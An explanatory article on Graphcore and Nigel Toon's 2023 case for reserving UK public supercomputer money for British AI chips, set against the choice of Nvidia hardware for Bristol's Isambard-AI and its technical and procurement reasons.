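# Graphcore, Nigel Toon and the dispute over British chips in UK public supercomputers

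## Graphcore and Britain's 2023 plans for public AI computing

Graphcore is a semiconductor company in Bristol, England, that designs processors for artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the UK government committed about £900 million to public supercomputers for science and AI. Nigel Toon, Graphcore's co-founder and then chief executive, argued publicly, including in an open letter, that a large part of the money should go to British hardware. The main AI machine, Isambard-AI, is in Bristol but runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. The underlying disagreement is over whether a government that buys a supercomputer is paying only for researchers' computing time or also acting as a first large customer for a domestic industry.

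### The company and its chip

Toon and the engineer Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in July 2016, four years after they began working on the idea over lunch in a pub in Bath, according to Toon (2026), in *Nigel Toon steps down at Graphcore*. Toon had earlier helped to build Altera, an American maker of programmable chips, and Icera, a designer of modem chips that Nvidia later bought. Investors including Microsoft, Samsung and Dell backed the new firm, and a funding round at the end of 2020 valued it at more than $2.5 billion. Sales did not follow. In 2022 Graphcore took in $2.7 million and lost $205 million, so a big public order in 2023 would have mattered a great deal to it. (The Japanese group SoftBank bought the company in 2024, and Toon left in July 2026.)

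Graphcore makes accelerators, which are chips that specialise in certain heavy calculations. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The usual accelerator for this is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for drawing the images in computer games. A GPU is fast because large groups of its arithmetic units carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. It keeps most of its data in separate memory beside the processor (40 or 80 gigabytes on the Nvidia A100, the standard AI chip of the early 2020s). The processor must fetch numbers from this memory and write results back, and in many AI workloads the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

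Graphcore called its alternative the intelligence processing unit, or IPU. The 2020 version has 1,472 cores, each of which can run a different program. Each core has a little over 600 kilobytes of memory next to it, for a total of about 900 megabytes on the chip. The cores process the data in their own memory, wait until all have finished, exchange results and start again. Toon says Graphcore chose this design because memory on the chip delivers data faster than memory outside it and uses less energy.

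The IPU's drawback is that its 900 megabytes of on-chip memory is about a ninetieth of what the larger A100 holds. A model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, needs two gigabytes for the parameters alone. That is more than two IPUs can hold, and the intermediate results need further space. The system must either split the model across several chips or load parts of it from slower memory outside the chip. This is workable, and large models need many GPUs too, but IPUs run out of memory with much smaller models.

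Toon, a founder of Graphcore, also writes that many of the company's ideas can now be found in the latest GPUs and that it "led the way". But Nvidia was selling a GPU with one of the features he lists, dedicated units for multiplying matrices, in 2017, a year before Graphcore's first chip reached its first customer, Microsoft.

The software also differs. Programmers control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They write small routines, called kernels, which the GPU runs one after another on data in its large memory. Graphcore's equivalent, Poplar, starts from a map of the whole calculation. Its compiler works out in advance which core will do each operation and where each number will be stored.

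Most AI researchers write neither kind of code directly. They use general tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Poplar supports, so an ordinary model may well run on an IPU after a few changes, but getting it to run well is harder. If a project depends on a handwritten CUDA kernel, someone has to write an IPU version. Settings that suit 80 gigabytes of memory can fail with 900 megabytes. A program that changes the shape of its calculation as it runs is poorly suited to a compiler that plans everything beforehand. A research group with years of Nvidia code therefore needs engineers to adapt it before a different chip is useful to the group, however good the chip is. This is the lock-in that both sides of the dispute discuss.

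Graphcore designs its chips in Britain, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, as it does Nvidia's A100. Buying IPUs would therefore have supported a British designer without giving the UK its own supply chain.

### What the Future of Compute review found and proposed

The government had already asked an independent panel what computing the country needed. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice president of research at Google, chaired the panel. The government published its conclusions on 6 March 2023 as the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*. "Compute" here means processing power, memory, storage and networks at a scale far beyond everyday computers.

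The panel put the UK's share of world computing capacity at 1.3% in November 2022. The country's most powerful public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th in the world, and the leading American machine, Frontier, was about 56 times as powerful. In 2005 the UK had been level with Japan, behind only the United States. These comparisons rely on the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard test and omits much of what private companies own. They are therefore a fair guide to public science machines but a weaker one to a country's total capacity.

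For AI the position was worse than the ranking suggests, because ARCHER2 is built around conventional processors rather than accelerators. By the panel's breakdown, public-sector researchers had 984 A100s across three systems, plus 504 of an older Nvidia model on a fourth. Italy's Leonardo had about 14,000 A100s and the American machine Perlmutter had 6,000, although AI researchers shared both machines with other sciences. Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. One group from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind trained its neural networks for quantum chemistry on a German supercomputer because no public machine in Britain could handle the work.

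Two of the panel's ten recommendations led directly to the machines in this dispute.

The first was an exascale computer, which can perform at least a billion billion (10^18) floating-point operations a second. A floating-point operation is roughly one calculation on two numbers. The panel wanted at least 250 petaflops, a quarter of the full target, straight away, and then compatible hardware to reach exascale by 2026. The computer was to serve all of science, from climate models to engine design, and include accelerators for AI.

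The other was an AI Research Resource, a pool of at least 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators for academic and commercial AI researchers, to be in place by summer 2023. The panel based the number on what British academics already had, what competitors were spending and the size of recent training runs. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, so 3,000 accelerators would be enough to train a larger model and still run small experiments.

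Neither recommendation named a supplier. The term "accelerator" covers IPUs as well as GPUs, and the panel listed investment in mixed hardware among the practices of countries that do well in computing. The UK's public machines are divided into national systems (Tier 1), regional systems (Tier 2) and systems belonging to single universities (Tier 3). The review said Tier 2 "in particular" should offer a wider range of AI accelerators than the exascale machine would. Under that plan, a company like Graphcore had a clear opening in the regional centres but no promise of a place in Tier 1.

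The timetable also put newcomers at a disadvantage, though the panel did not say so. A deadline a few months off favours chips that a supplier can deliver in thousands and that researchers already know how to use. The panel warned that many British scientific programs would need re-engineering or rebuilding to use accelerators at exascale, and it asked for money for engineers to do this work. That warning concerned the move from conventional processors to accelerators of any make, but a second move, from GPUs to IPUs, would need the same engineers, and the panel reported that they were leaving universities over low pay and short contracts.

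The review named Graphcore as one of three private British successes in green computing, alongside Arm, the Cambridge processor designer, and Iceotope, which makes liquid cooling systems. The panel praised Graphcore's IPUs as energy-efficient. It then made the suggestion most useful to Toon's side, that government could act as a "buyer of first resort", taking on the risk of new technology by being its first customer. As American precedents, it cited the bulk purchase of integrated circuits in 1962 and the market that the US government created for private space launches in the 2000s.

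The review gives some support for buying British AI chips, but less than the phrase suggests when quoted alone. The formal recommendation applies to "cutting-edge sustainability technology", so an IPU would have to qualify on its energy use, and it does not restrict the purchase to British firms. For the rest of computing, the panel asked only that government evaluate whether the approach could work. Other parts of the review are somewhat closer to Toon's position. The panel listed investment in domestic supply chains among the practices of leading countries, cited the $52 billion that the United States had set aside for semiconductors, and thought the UK should adopt all the practices on its list. Still, none of the ten recommendations reserves a share of spending for domestic suppliers. The review could be read as supporting state help for British chip firms, but it does not make clear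 whether the AI Research Resource was the place to provide it.

### The March 2023 Budget and the two machines

Nine days after the review came out, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, committed around £900 million to carrying out its recommendations, saying that "AI needs computing horsepower" (quoted in Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*). The money was for two projects. The UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, a press release from the day after the Budget, lists both an exascale supercomputer and "a dedicated AI Research Resource". Computing's headline and an MP's question to ministers on Budget day both assigned the whole sum to one machine. In *ICT*, the minister's written reply to the MP, George Freeman (2023) confirmed that the money was for both projects and said the spending was subject to approval of a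 business case.

The two projects had separate sites and separate announcements.

| Date in 2023 | Exascale machine | AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Panel recommends full exascale by 2026 | Panel recommends at least 3,000 accelerators by summer |
| 15 March | Shares in the Budget's £900 million | Shares in the Budget's £900 million |
| 13 September | | Government confirms Bristol as the site of Isambard-AI |
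| 9 October | Government names Edinburgh as preferred site | |
| 1 November | | Government triples funding and adds a Cambridge machine, Dawn |

Graphcore had some reason to hope before the Budget. The Next Platform, a trade publication, relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Hunt was considering a machine built from British companies' systems and chips. The publication named Graphcore and Arm as candidates. The official announcement did not require the systems or chips to come from British companies.

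Graphcore planned to deliver a large computer of its own, called Good, in 2024, with 8,192 future IPUs and more than 10 exaflops of AI performance, for about $120 million. That speed can't be compared directly with the 1.1 exaflops of Frontier, which cost about $600 million, because the two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic. AI calculations can use less precise numbers, often 16 bits long, and a chip can process many more of those per second. The Top500 test and much scientific simulation use 64-bit numbers. The review lists Leonardo at 175 petaflops on the standard test and 10 exaflops for AI, more than fifty times as much. Graphcore's existing chips were made for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so they were plausible candidates for an AI machine but poorly suited to be the core of a general scientific computer.

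Phil Brown, a Graphcore vice president, told The Next Platform in 2022 that IPUs could be one part of a mixed exascale system. The publication noted that only part of such a machine has the accelerator, which limits the size of the largest job it can run.

In November the government gave the AI Research Resource's original budget, from March, as £100 million. That implies roughly £800 million of the £900 million was for the exascale computer, whose main users were not AI researchers. A share of the £900 million for AI chips would therefore have been mostly a share of the exascale budget. Reserving a tenth of the whole for British firms would have meant £90 million, compared with £10 million for a tenth of the AI money.

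The larger machine was also less certain to be built. UKRI, the public body that funds research, said in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* that delivery was subject to approval of a full business case, with a bidder to install the first part in 2025. EPCC, the university centre that would run the computer, promised in *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) that it would be fifty times faster than any in the country and housed in a new £31 million wing. The next government cancelled the project in 2024 and revived it a year later.

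The AI machine moved faster, and its hardware was fairly clear from the start. In the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK's most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*, the September announcement, ministers already described Isambard-AI as a cluster of "thousands of state-of-the-art graphics processing units". An IPU is not a GPU. Whatever chance Graphcore had of supplying the main processors had probably gone by then, several weeks before the government named the chip supplier. (Bristol was also about to receive Isambard 3, a separate and smaller supercomputer with a confusingly similar name.)

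The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* named the supplier on 1 November, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers raised the AI Research Resource's funding from £100 million to £300 million, of which £225 million was for Isambard-AI, a machine by the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia chips. Dawn, at Cambridge, would have more than 1,000 chips from Intel, also American, so the government was evidently willing to buy accelerators from a company other than Nvidia. StackHPC, a small British firm, was a delivery partner for Dawn alongside Dell, but neither machine would use a British-designed accelerator.

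## Toon's case for reserving public money for British chips

Toon had asked for a different result seven months earlier. On 31 March 2023, sixteen days after the Budget, he addressed an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, with copies to Hunt and to Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. (WIRED later dated the letter to May, but Graphcore's own copy carries the March date.) In *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute* (2023), Toon welcomed the £900 million but said he had seen no signal that the government would include British technology in its AI computing. He made three requests:

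- Direct "a large percentage" of the budget for computer systems to British technology companies.
- Include British AI accelerators alongside conventional processors and GPUs.
- "Resist the lure" of large foreign technology companies that are trying to edge British ones out.

Only Toon's request for a large percentage is an earmark, a share of a public budget that the government reserves in advance for a class of supplier. He gave no figure, so the cost depends on what "large" means and how much of the £900 million was for hardware. According to Data Center Dynamics (2023), an official notice that autumn valued the exascale machine's contract at about £348 million. With the AI Research Resource's original £100 million, the total is roughly £450 million. A fifth of that would have been £90 million, about forty times Graphcore's 2022 sales and close to the price of the Good computer the company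 was planning.

The Future of Compute review, published by the UK government, favoured mixed hardware but proposed no national quota, so it supports the mixture of chips more than the reserved share. The panel also wrote that "diverse supply chains" should underpin the country's computing. But diversity there means several suppliers or several kinds of chip, so an American start-up's processor would count as much as a British one.

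A quota would have raised a legal problem too. The UK belongs to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which generally forbids members to favour domestic suppliers in the contracts it covers. The agreement allows exceptions, including one for prototypes that a government commissions for research, so ministers had some room to support a new British chip. Reserving a large part of an ordinary supercomputer contract would have been much harder to defend.

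### Engineers, habits and new kinds of research

Toon's economic argument starts from Arm, which trained engineers who went on to found other British hardware companies. He concluded that public orders for British chips would provide computing power and also build up teams able to design the next generation of hardware. Graduates could then find work in Bristol or Cambridge instead of San Francisco or Santa Clara, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

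Arm's history shows that a successful chip designer trains founders, but Toon also needed evidence that public orders make a chip designer successful. The review's American examples of government acting as a first customer are better evidence for this, though he didn't cite them. Arm also fits poorly with his complaint that overseas rivals buy out British inventions. Foreign ownership may move profits and decisions abroad, but SoftBank had owned Arm since 2016, and Arm's engineers were still designing processors in Cambridge.

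Toon wrote that Nvidia had used its dominant position to supply GPUs to British researchers at low cost. Researchers then got used to GPUs, and the popular tools and techniques of AI came to suit what GPUs do well. A rival chip therefore starts at a disadvantage even if its design is better. Toon concluded that the government should correct this by buying other hardware.

The mechanism is plausible. A student who learns on Nvidia chips writes code for them, the next student inherits the code, and the department requests Nvidia chips again in its next grant application. Toon gave no prices, but the review contains some independent support. Nvidia owned a supercomputer in Britain, Cambridge-1, and let some university and NHS researchers use it for free. A team from University College London and King's College London relied on it to build AI models of brain scans because the public machines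 could not support the work. The panel called such access "ad hoc" and "preferential" and said that important public research could not depend on it in the long term. None of this shows that Nvidia meant to exclude competitors, and its free computing filled a gap that the government had left.

Even if Toon was right about lock-in, that alone doesn't justify reserving money for British chips, because there are other ways to reduce it. Intel's accelerators in Dawn also give researchers a reason to write code that runs on more than one company's chips, and paying programmers to adapt existing code would help too. Lock-in is also partly an argument against buying IPUs, because the more researchers are used to other chips, the longer a machine with IPUs would stand partly idle while they learn to use it. A government could reasonably accept that idle time for the sake of later competition, but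 it would need to budget for it, and Toon's letter doesn't propose any training or software adaptation.

Toon objected that Nvidia's dominance left users without a choice, but reserving a share for British accelerators would also have limited competition. Graphcore was probably the only British company that could supply AI accelerators by the thousand in 2023, and it is the only prospective supplier he named. As the only serious bidder, it would have faced little pressure on its price.

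Toon also argued that different hardware makes different research possible. Researchers who have only GPUs tend to choose methods that run well on them, whereas the IPU's independent cores may make irregular calculations more practical. If every public machine uses GPUs, researchers won't find out which of the neglected methods work well. This is a sound reason for a country to own some unusual hardware, but it gives little basis for deciding how much. Toon did not name a result that researchers had reached on IPUs and could not have reached on GPUs.

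### The American laboratories

Most of Toon's evidence that other governments had already accepted the case for variety came from the United States. He listed three national laboratories, Argonne, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, that had invested in processors made for AI, including IPUs. He also named public research centres in Germany and South Korea. He implied that if foreign taxpayers were buying Graphcore's systems, British taxpayers could buy them without reckless risk.

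These customers count in Graphcore's favour, since they had no patriotic reason to choose it. The Next Platform described the American work as testing how IPUs handled workloads in large systems, and reported that Argonne found the results "impressive". The American government had bought the accelerators for Frontier, its first exascale machine, from AMD, a much larger American company. So the American example supports buying some IPUs and measuring what they can do, which is close to what the review wanted from the regional centres, but it only weakly supports spending a large share of a national budget on them.

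The laboratories Toon cited were also buying from abroad. If the US government had reserved the money for American suppliers, as he wanted the UK government to do for British ones, Graphcore might have lost those customers.

The Hartree Centre, a publicly funded British computing centre that works with industry, had reached an agreement with Graphcore in May 2022 through its parent body, the Science and Technology Facilities Council. The centre's *A new collaboration for industry engagement with exascale computing* describes this as adopting IPUs in its supercomputing cluster, although the first researchers were to use them through G-Core Labs' commercial cloud service. Graphcore would provide training, and the council would report back on how well IPUs sped up its work. One intended use was simulating fusion power plants. The partners also agreed to explore how they might support Britain's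 exascale plans.

That qualifies Toon's complaint that the government had shown no interest in British technology, since a public body had been working with Graphcore for almost a year when he wrote. But he was writing about national supercomputers, and giving one centre's researchers cloud access is much less than including Graphcore's chips in one.

### The offer of 3,000 IPUs

Toon ended his letter by saying that Graphcore had offered to reserve up to 3,000 IPUs for the project in a data centre in South Wales, where they were "installed and ready to go". As eeNews Europe explained, Graphcore sells its chips inside complete systems, which it calls pods, so it was offering working computers.

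The number matches the review's minimum of 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators for the AI Research Resource, but accelerators vary so much that an equal number doesn't guarantee equal capability. Based on the memory figures for the two chips, 3,000 IPUs would have about 2.7 terabytes on the chips themselves, while 3,000 of the larger A100s would have 240 terabytes beside their processors. Harris writes in *Turing's Mill* that Isambard-AI was to have 5,448 of a newer Nvidia chip. The word "reserve" also leaves the terms unclear, as Toon didn't give a price or say how long the government could keep the machines.

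Toon could offer speed. The review wanted the resource in place by summer 2023, and the world was short of GPUs. PC Pro's *Government orders 5,000 gpus for 'britgpt'* quotes Vasilis Kapsalis, of the data company VAST, who said the shortage was the reason for buying the chips centrally. Isambard-AI would not be complete until 2024 at the earliest. The panel had foreseen such a delay and suggested renting commercial cloud computing in the meantime, partly as a pilot for the permanent system. A short contract for a few hundred of Graphcore's IPUs would have fitted that suggestion well, and was the part of the letter easiest for ministers to try. It would have cost much less than an earmark and shown how many British researchers could use the chips.

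### The purchase that specified GPUs

*UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips* (Rosenvinge, 2023) cited a Telegraph report that by August government officials were talking to Nvidia, AMD and Intel about equipment for the AI Research Resource. UKRI was leading the purchase, and an order for up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs was reportedly at an advanced stage. Graphcore, which unlike those three companies does not sell GPUs, was not among them.

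In October Graphcore complained to WIRED that the £100 million chip tender specified GPUs and so excluded IPUs. It added that British researchers could use its chips through Argonne, in the United States. The remark about Argonne was effective publicity but left out the Hartree agreement.

The complaint about the specification is stronger than any argument in the letter for earmarks, because the government could have addressed it without favouring British companies. A buyer can specify the work, such as training a model of a certain size within a certain number of days, and let any supplier show that its machine can do it. Graphcore might well have lost such a contest on performance, software or price, but by specifying GPUs the government ruled it out before anyone had made the comparison. The government may have had good reasons to insist on GPUs, above all the code that researchers already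 had, but a buyer can include the cost of adapting code when it scores the bids.

The official notice for Isambard-AI has the same restriction. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI*, published on 10 November 2023, describes a "new GPU-based" system and names Hewlett Packard as the supplier, with a value of £176 million. It is a voluntary ex-ante transparency notice, which public bodies use when they intend to award a contract without advertising it first. This suggests that Graphcore had no open competition to enter for this contract, regardless of the GPU wording.

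Soon afterwards, UKRI used broader wording that did not require GPUs. In January 2024 it opened a three-week call for organisations to host the next part of the AI Research Resource, according to UKRI's *AI Research Resource funding opportunity launches* (2024). With up to £500 million available, it asked for at least 2,000 GPUs "or equivalent AI-optimised compute architecture". An IPU system could qualify if its host could show that it was equivalent, but Graphcore would still have needed a host to choose its chips.

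Toon had ties to these institutions. Penguin Random House's author page, *Nigel Toon*, lists him as a non-executive director of UKRI and a former member of the Prime Minister's Business Council. The page gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether he was on the board while UKRI was arranging the purchase. If he was, he would normally have had to stay out of a decision affecting his own company.

Toon was also due to attend the AI Safety Summit. In an interview just before it, UKTN's *Getting AI safety right* (2023), he warned against letting large technology companies shape AI regulation. The documented objection about hardware is Graphcore's complaint about the GPU-only tender, which came before Isambard-AI's chips were announced.

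### "Tech colonisation" and the government's position

Toon used much stronger language about national independence. Startups Magazine's *UK chipmaker loses key investor in latest financial blow* quotes him as warning that Britain was "heading towards a world of tech colonisation" by American companies and could "lose some of our tech sovereignty". The magazine links the remark to his call to use Graphcore's chips in the exascale machine but doesn't say where he made it, so the quotation is second-hand and lacks its original context.

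Fortune (2023) reported that Toon told a Bloomberg conference in London on 24 October 2023 that Britain and Europe could face a "century of humiliation" if they invested too little in new technology. The phrase is the Chinese name for the period from the 1840s to the 1940s, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited China. Toon called Britain's planned spending on computing inadequate and said Graphcore would "probably have it easier" in the United States. According to Startups Magazine, some of the company's investors had been pressing it to consider moving there.

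Colonisation is a strong word for buying a computer from abroad, and whether it fits depends on what sovereignty means. A British university runs Isambard-AI in Bristol, but Toon was concerned with who designs the chips and who owns the designer. In an earlier interview with Tech Monitor, which Graphcore republished, he said he did not intend to let the company fall into foreign ownership and hoped to list it on a stock market. A domestic designer could give a country some protection if a foreign government restricted sales or a foreign supplier served larger customers first. That protection is limited when the factory is in Taiwan. American export rules could also still affect chips designed in Britain, and in November 2023 new ones led Graphcore to cut most of its operations in China.

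The government did offer the industry help from a different budget. In its semiconductor strategy of May 2023, it promised up to £200 million over 2023–25 and up to £1 billion over the decade. The European Union was planning €43 billion, so Toon's general complaint about the scale of British support is easy to understand. But his own request was also large, since reserving £90 million of the supercomputer money for British firms would have increased the support offered to the whole sector in the strategy's first two years by almost half.

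Ministers' public statements did not take up the argument for an earmark. The science department told PC Pro in 2023 that it was committed to "a thriving compute environment", a phrase that did not commit it to any particular supplier. Under a later government, the department said in a written answer of June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that procurement decisions rest on value for money, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers". This rejects nationality as a test for choosing between bids, but it leaves room for the government to create demand that British firms are well placed to meet. The government published a plan to do so for AI hardware in the same month.

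## The case for Nvidia hardware in Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, housed in HPE Cray cabinets in a university car park on the edge of Bristol. Each GH200 combines an H100 GPU, the successor to the A100, with a conventional 72-core processor. Arm, a British company, designed those cores, but the H100 does most of the AI work. The machine's designers at the University of Bristol expected the £225 million machine to cost more than £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff.

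The first 168 chips arrived in March 2024, and researchers started using them that summer. The full service opened in July 2025, as reported in insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) gives the building time as under 18 months, compared with three to five years for a traditional supercomputer. Full service opened about 21 months after the October 2023 contract, which is still fast, although the team had planned on 12 months.

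Isambard-AI entered the Top500 list in 11th place in June 2025. It ran the Top500 test at about 216 petaflops, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The university also advertises 21 exaflops, about a hundred times as much, but that is a theoretical peak for 8-bit AI arithmetic, whereas the Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers.

The advertised figure also assumes that the chips can skip half the numbers in a model's tables because they are zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia calls this "sparsity" and rates a GH200 at 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit work with it. Without sparsity, the whole machine's peak is about 10.8 exaflops for 8-bit work and about 5.4 for 16-bit work. On the standard 64-bit measure, Isambard-AI reaches only about a fifth of an exaflop.

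### How the university chose its supplier

In early July 2023 the government asked British supercomputing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol was already building Isambard 3 and had a site with up to 5 megawatts of power. In mid-July Bristol proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs, and officials then asked for one as large as the power supply allowed. So GPUs were part of the plan about two months before any supplier could bid.

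The University of Bristol invited bids on 13 September, the day the government announced the project, and gave suppliers two weeks. It invited only the seven members of a panel in NEUPC's *Servers, Storage and Solutions National Agreement (SSSNA)*, an existing list of approved suppliers that universities can use without advertising each contract. The panel includes HPE, Dell and Lenovo, but not Graphcore.

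The university's requirement for GPUs was pass or fail, which ruled out any bid built on Graphcore's IPUs. Otherwise, a panel member could have offered them in its own bid. Graphcore sold through partners and let customers choose the make of server, and Dell had invested in the company.

HPE, which was also supplying Isambard 3, made the only bid. The university had planned to give technical capability 80% of the marks for quality, but it had no other machine to compare with HPE's. The process showed that HPE's machine met the requirements, but not that Nvidia's chips were better than the alternatives.

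The designers write that they chose Nvidia because, in the third quarter of 2023, the H100 was the most capable GPU "with a mature software stack for AI". They had also asked for software that could keep up with rapid changes in AI tools. That explains why they preferred Nvidia to other GPU makers, but neither they nor the contract notice mentions IPUs. There seems to be no published reason for passing over Graphcore's chips.

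Simon McIntosh-Smith, who leads the Bristol supercomputing centre, had already tested an early IPU on scientific problems. *Using the Graphcore IPU for Traditional HPC Applications* (Louw and McIntosh-Smith, 2021) reported performance comparable to that of modern GPUs on calculations over regular grids, such as fluid simulations. His team also supported a public test system of 16 IPUs under ExCALIBUR, a British programme for research software. Users of that system had to fit their programs into small memories and do without 64-bit arithmetic. The Bristol group therefore knew what IPUs could do and what made them awkward, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the choice of Nvidia hardware. The group may well have taken what it knew into account without publishing its reasoning.

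### Software, scale and the deadline

The software argument for Nvidia is that a research computer exists to produce research, and in 2023 most AI researchers already had code that ran on Nvidia GPUs.

Independent tests in Germany show that code could need adapting to run on IPUs. In *Performance and Power*, John, Nassyr and colleagues (2024) compared accelerators at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre by training models through PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are supposed to make code portable. The same basic code worked on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but the IPUs needed a separate version, which the researchers adapted from Graphcore's own examples. They also found that new ways of speeding up AI models typically reach Nvidia's hardware first and AMD's later. The researchers were specialists at a major computing centre, and a small university group would probably have found the work harder.

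HPE also had a better record with large machines. It had built Frontier, the American exascale computer, from the same family of cabinets. Graphcore's standard systems went up to 256 IPUs, and a 1,024-IPU version was available only for early access, according to Graphcore's *Product description*. A machine with several thousand IPUs might have worked, but Bristol would have taken a risk that it could avoid with HPE. The contract also required five years of support, so Graphcore's heavy losses mattered.

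The deadline is a weaker argument for Nvidia hardware than it first appears, because Toon had offered working IPUs more than two years before Isambard-AI fully opened. But it does support choosing a familiar design for the permanent machine, because the Bristol team had to build the data centre and the computer at the same time.

### How the chips compare

Toon did not specify which generation of IPU he was offering, so the comparison below uses the Bow IPU, Graphcore's newest in 2023 and the choice most favourable to him. The figures are the makers' peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic without the sparsity shortcut. Graphcore publishes its figures for a unit of four chips, so the table shows a quarter of each.

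| | Bow IPU | GH200 in Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | 349 teraflops | 990 teraflops |
| Fast memory per chip | 0.9 GB | 96 GB |
| Speed of the fast memory | 65 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Slower attached memory per chip | up to 64 GB | 120 GB |
| Number of chips | 3,000 | 5,448 |
| Total 16-bit arithmetic | 1.05 exaflops | 5.39 exaflops |
| Total fast memory | 2.7 TB | 523 TB |

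Isambard-AI can do about five times as much arithmetic as Toon's 3,000 IPUs and has nearly 200 times as much fast memory, partly because it has more chips. Each Nvidia GH200 chip does 2.8 times as much arithmetic as an IPU and has about 107 times as much fast memory, but the IPU reads its smaller memory about 16 times as fast.

The comparison is a little unfair to Toon, since he wrote his letter months before Bristol bought anything. The Future of Compute review used Nvidia's A100 as its yardstick, and that chip is rated at 312 teraflops, slightly less than a Bow IPU. Graphcore's chip was competitive in arithmetic speed with the GPUs that British researchers already had, but by the autumn it was competing with one nearly three times as fast.

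Comparing the number of chips is also slightly misleading, because Bristol's real limit was electricity. A unit of four Bow IPUs can draw up to 1,700 watts, so five megawatts could power about 11,700 IPUs, with nothing left for cooling or the servers that control them. Their combined arithmetic speed would be roughly 4.1 exaflops, about three quarters of Isambard-AI's 16-bit peak.

Memory was the larger problem, especially for language models. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the parameter and the recent history of its adjustments. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before any intermediate results. Two GH200s can hold this in their fast memory, whereas it would fill the on-chip memory of 125 IPUs. The IPUs could keep most of it in slower memory outside the chip, but they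 would then lose much of the speed that Graphcore designed them for.

When a model is spread over many chips, each chip often holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The later chips wait for the first results to arrive, and the early ones then wait for corrections to come back. John and colleagues had this problem at Jülich with four IPUs of the generation before Bow. They had to shrink their language model from 800 million parameters to 117 million and split it across all four chips. Even then it trained at no more than 193 tokens (pieces of words) a second, while a GH200 processed up to 47,505 a second with the larger model. This isn't a fair comparison of the chips, since Graphcore's own instructions called for at least 16 IPUs for this kind of training, but it shows how badly a language model can run on too small an IPU system.

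IPUs could run language models in larger systems. eeNews Europe reported that Graphcore had demonstrated a rival to ChatGPT on its hardware the week before Toon's letter.

Graphcore did better in the Jülich team's other test, which trained ResNet50, a much smaller model that recognises images. A single IPU handled about 1,890 images a second. The researchers called its energy efficiency "very promising" and found that IPUs beat GPUs on this measure in some tests. However, the team's timings left out the close to an hour that the IPU spent preparing the model, and the IPU relied on code that Graphcore had optimised. Still, the result supports the review's praise for the IPU as an energy-efficient chip. It suggests that IPUs were a reasonable purchase for particular kinds of work but a poor choice as the main processor in a national machine that many researchers wanted for language models.

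### The first years of use

Close to 4,000 people used the full Isambard-AI machine in its first year, and every call for access was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. McIntosh-Smith said there that nobody could train a large language model from scratch in Britain before Isambard-AI. A team led from University College London has since used it to train models that handle Welsh, Cornish and other languages that the big companies neglect. The company Prima Mente has used it with NHS blood-test data to study the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. The government's AI Security Institute used it in a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily someone could corrupt a model through its training data, and found that a few hundred documents were enough.

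Start-ups also want time on the public machines. In three months, they submitted more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one GPU running for an hour), according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), an announcement from Sovereign AI, a government fund. Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million GPU hours a year, even running nonstop.

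This is good evidence that the country needed the machine and that researchers could use it, but weaker evidence for Nvidia in particular. The computing time is free to many users, which tends to attract applicants whatever chip is inside. Early use was also less impressive. Almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU hours on the first 168 chips between January and June 2025, which is only about a sixth of the time available if that figure covers everyone. No one ran a similar service with thousands of IPUs, so the effect of the choice of chip is unknown. But a machine that needed months of code conversion would be unlikely to reach 4,000 users in a year.

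### Is the software argument circular?

According to Toon's account of lock-in, researchers had code for Nvidia chips partly because cheap GPUs had shaped their habits. If he was right, a buyer who insists on mature software rewards the effects of lock-in, and each such purchase makes the next one easier to predict. Isambard-AI has probably added to the lock-in by giving thousands of people another reason to write code for Nvidia chips.

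But a biologist with a working Nvidia program in 2023 faced the same months of rewriting to move it to other chips, whether Nvidia had won its position through better products or through discounts. Lock-in mostly harms later buyers, who have less choice and may pay more. That justifies spending some public money to keep alternatives usable, but not making the main research machine harder to use.

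Nvidia hardware also doesn't force every researcher to write Nvidia-only code. The Bristol team tested memory speed on the first 168 chips using nine programming systems and got close to the hardware's full speed. Several of these systems also work on other companies' GPUs, so a group that writes in one of those can move to AMD or Intel later with less effort. Moving to IPUs would still take much more work.

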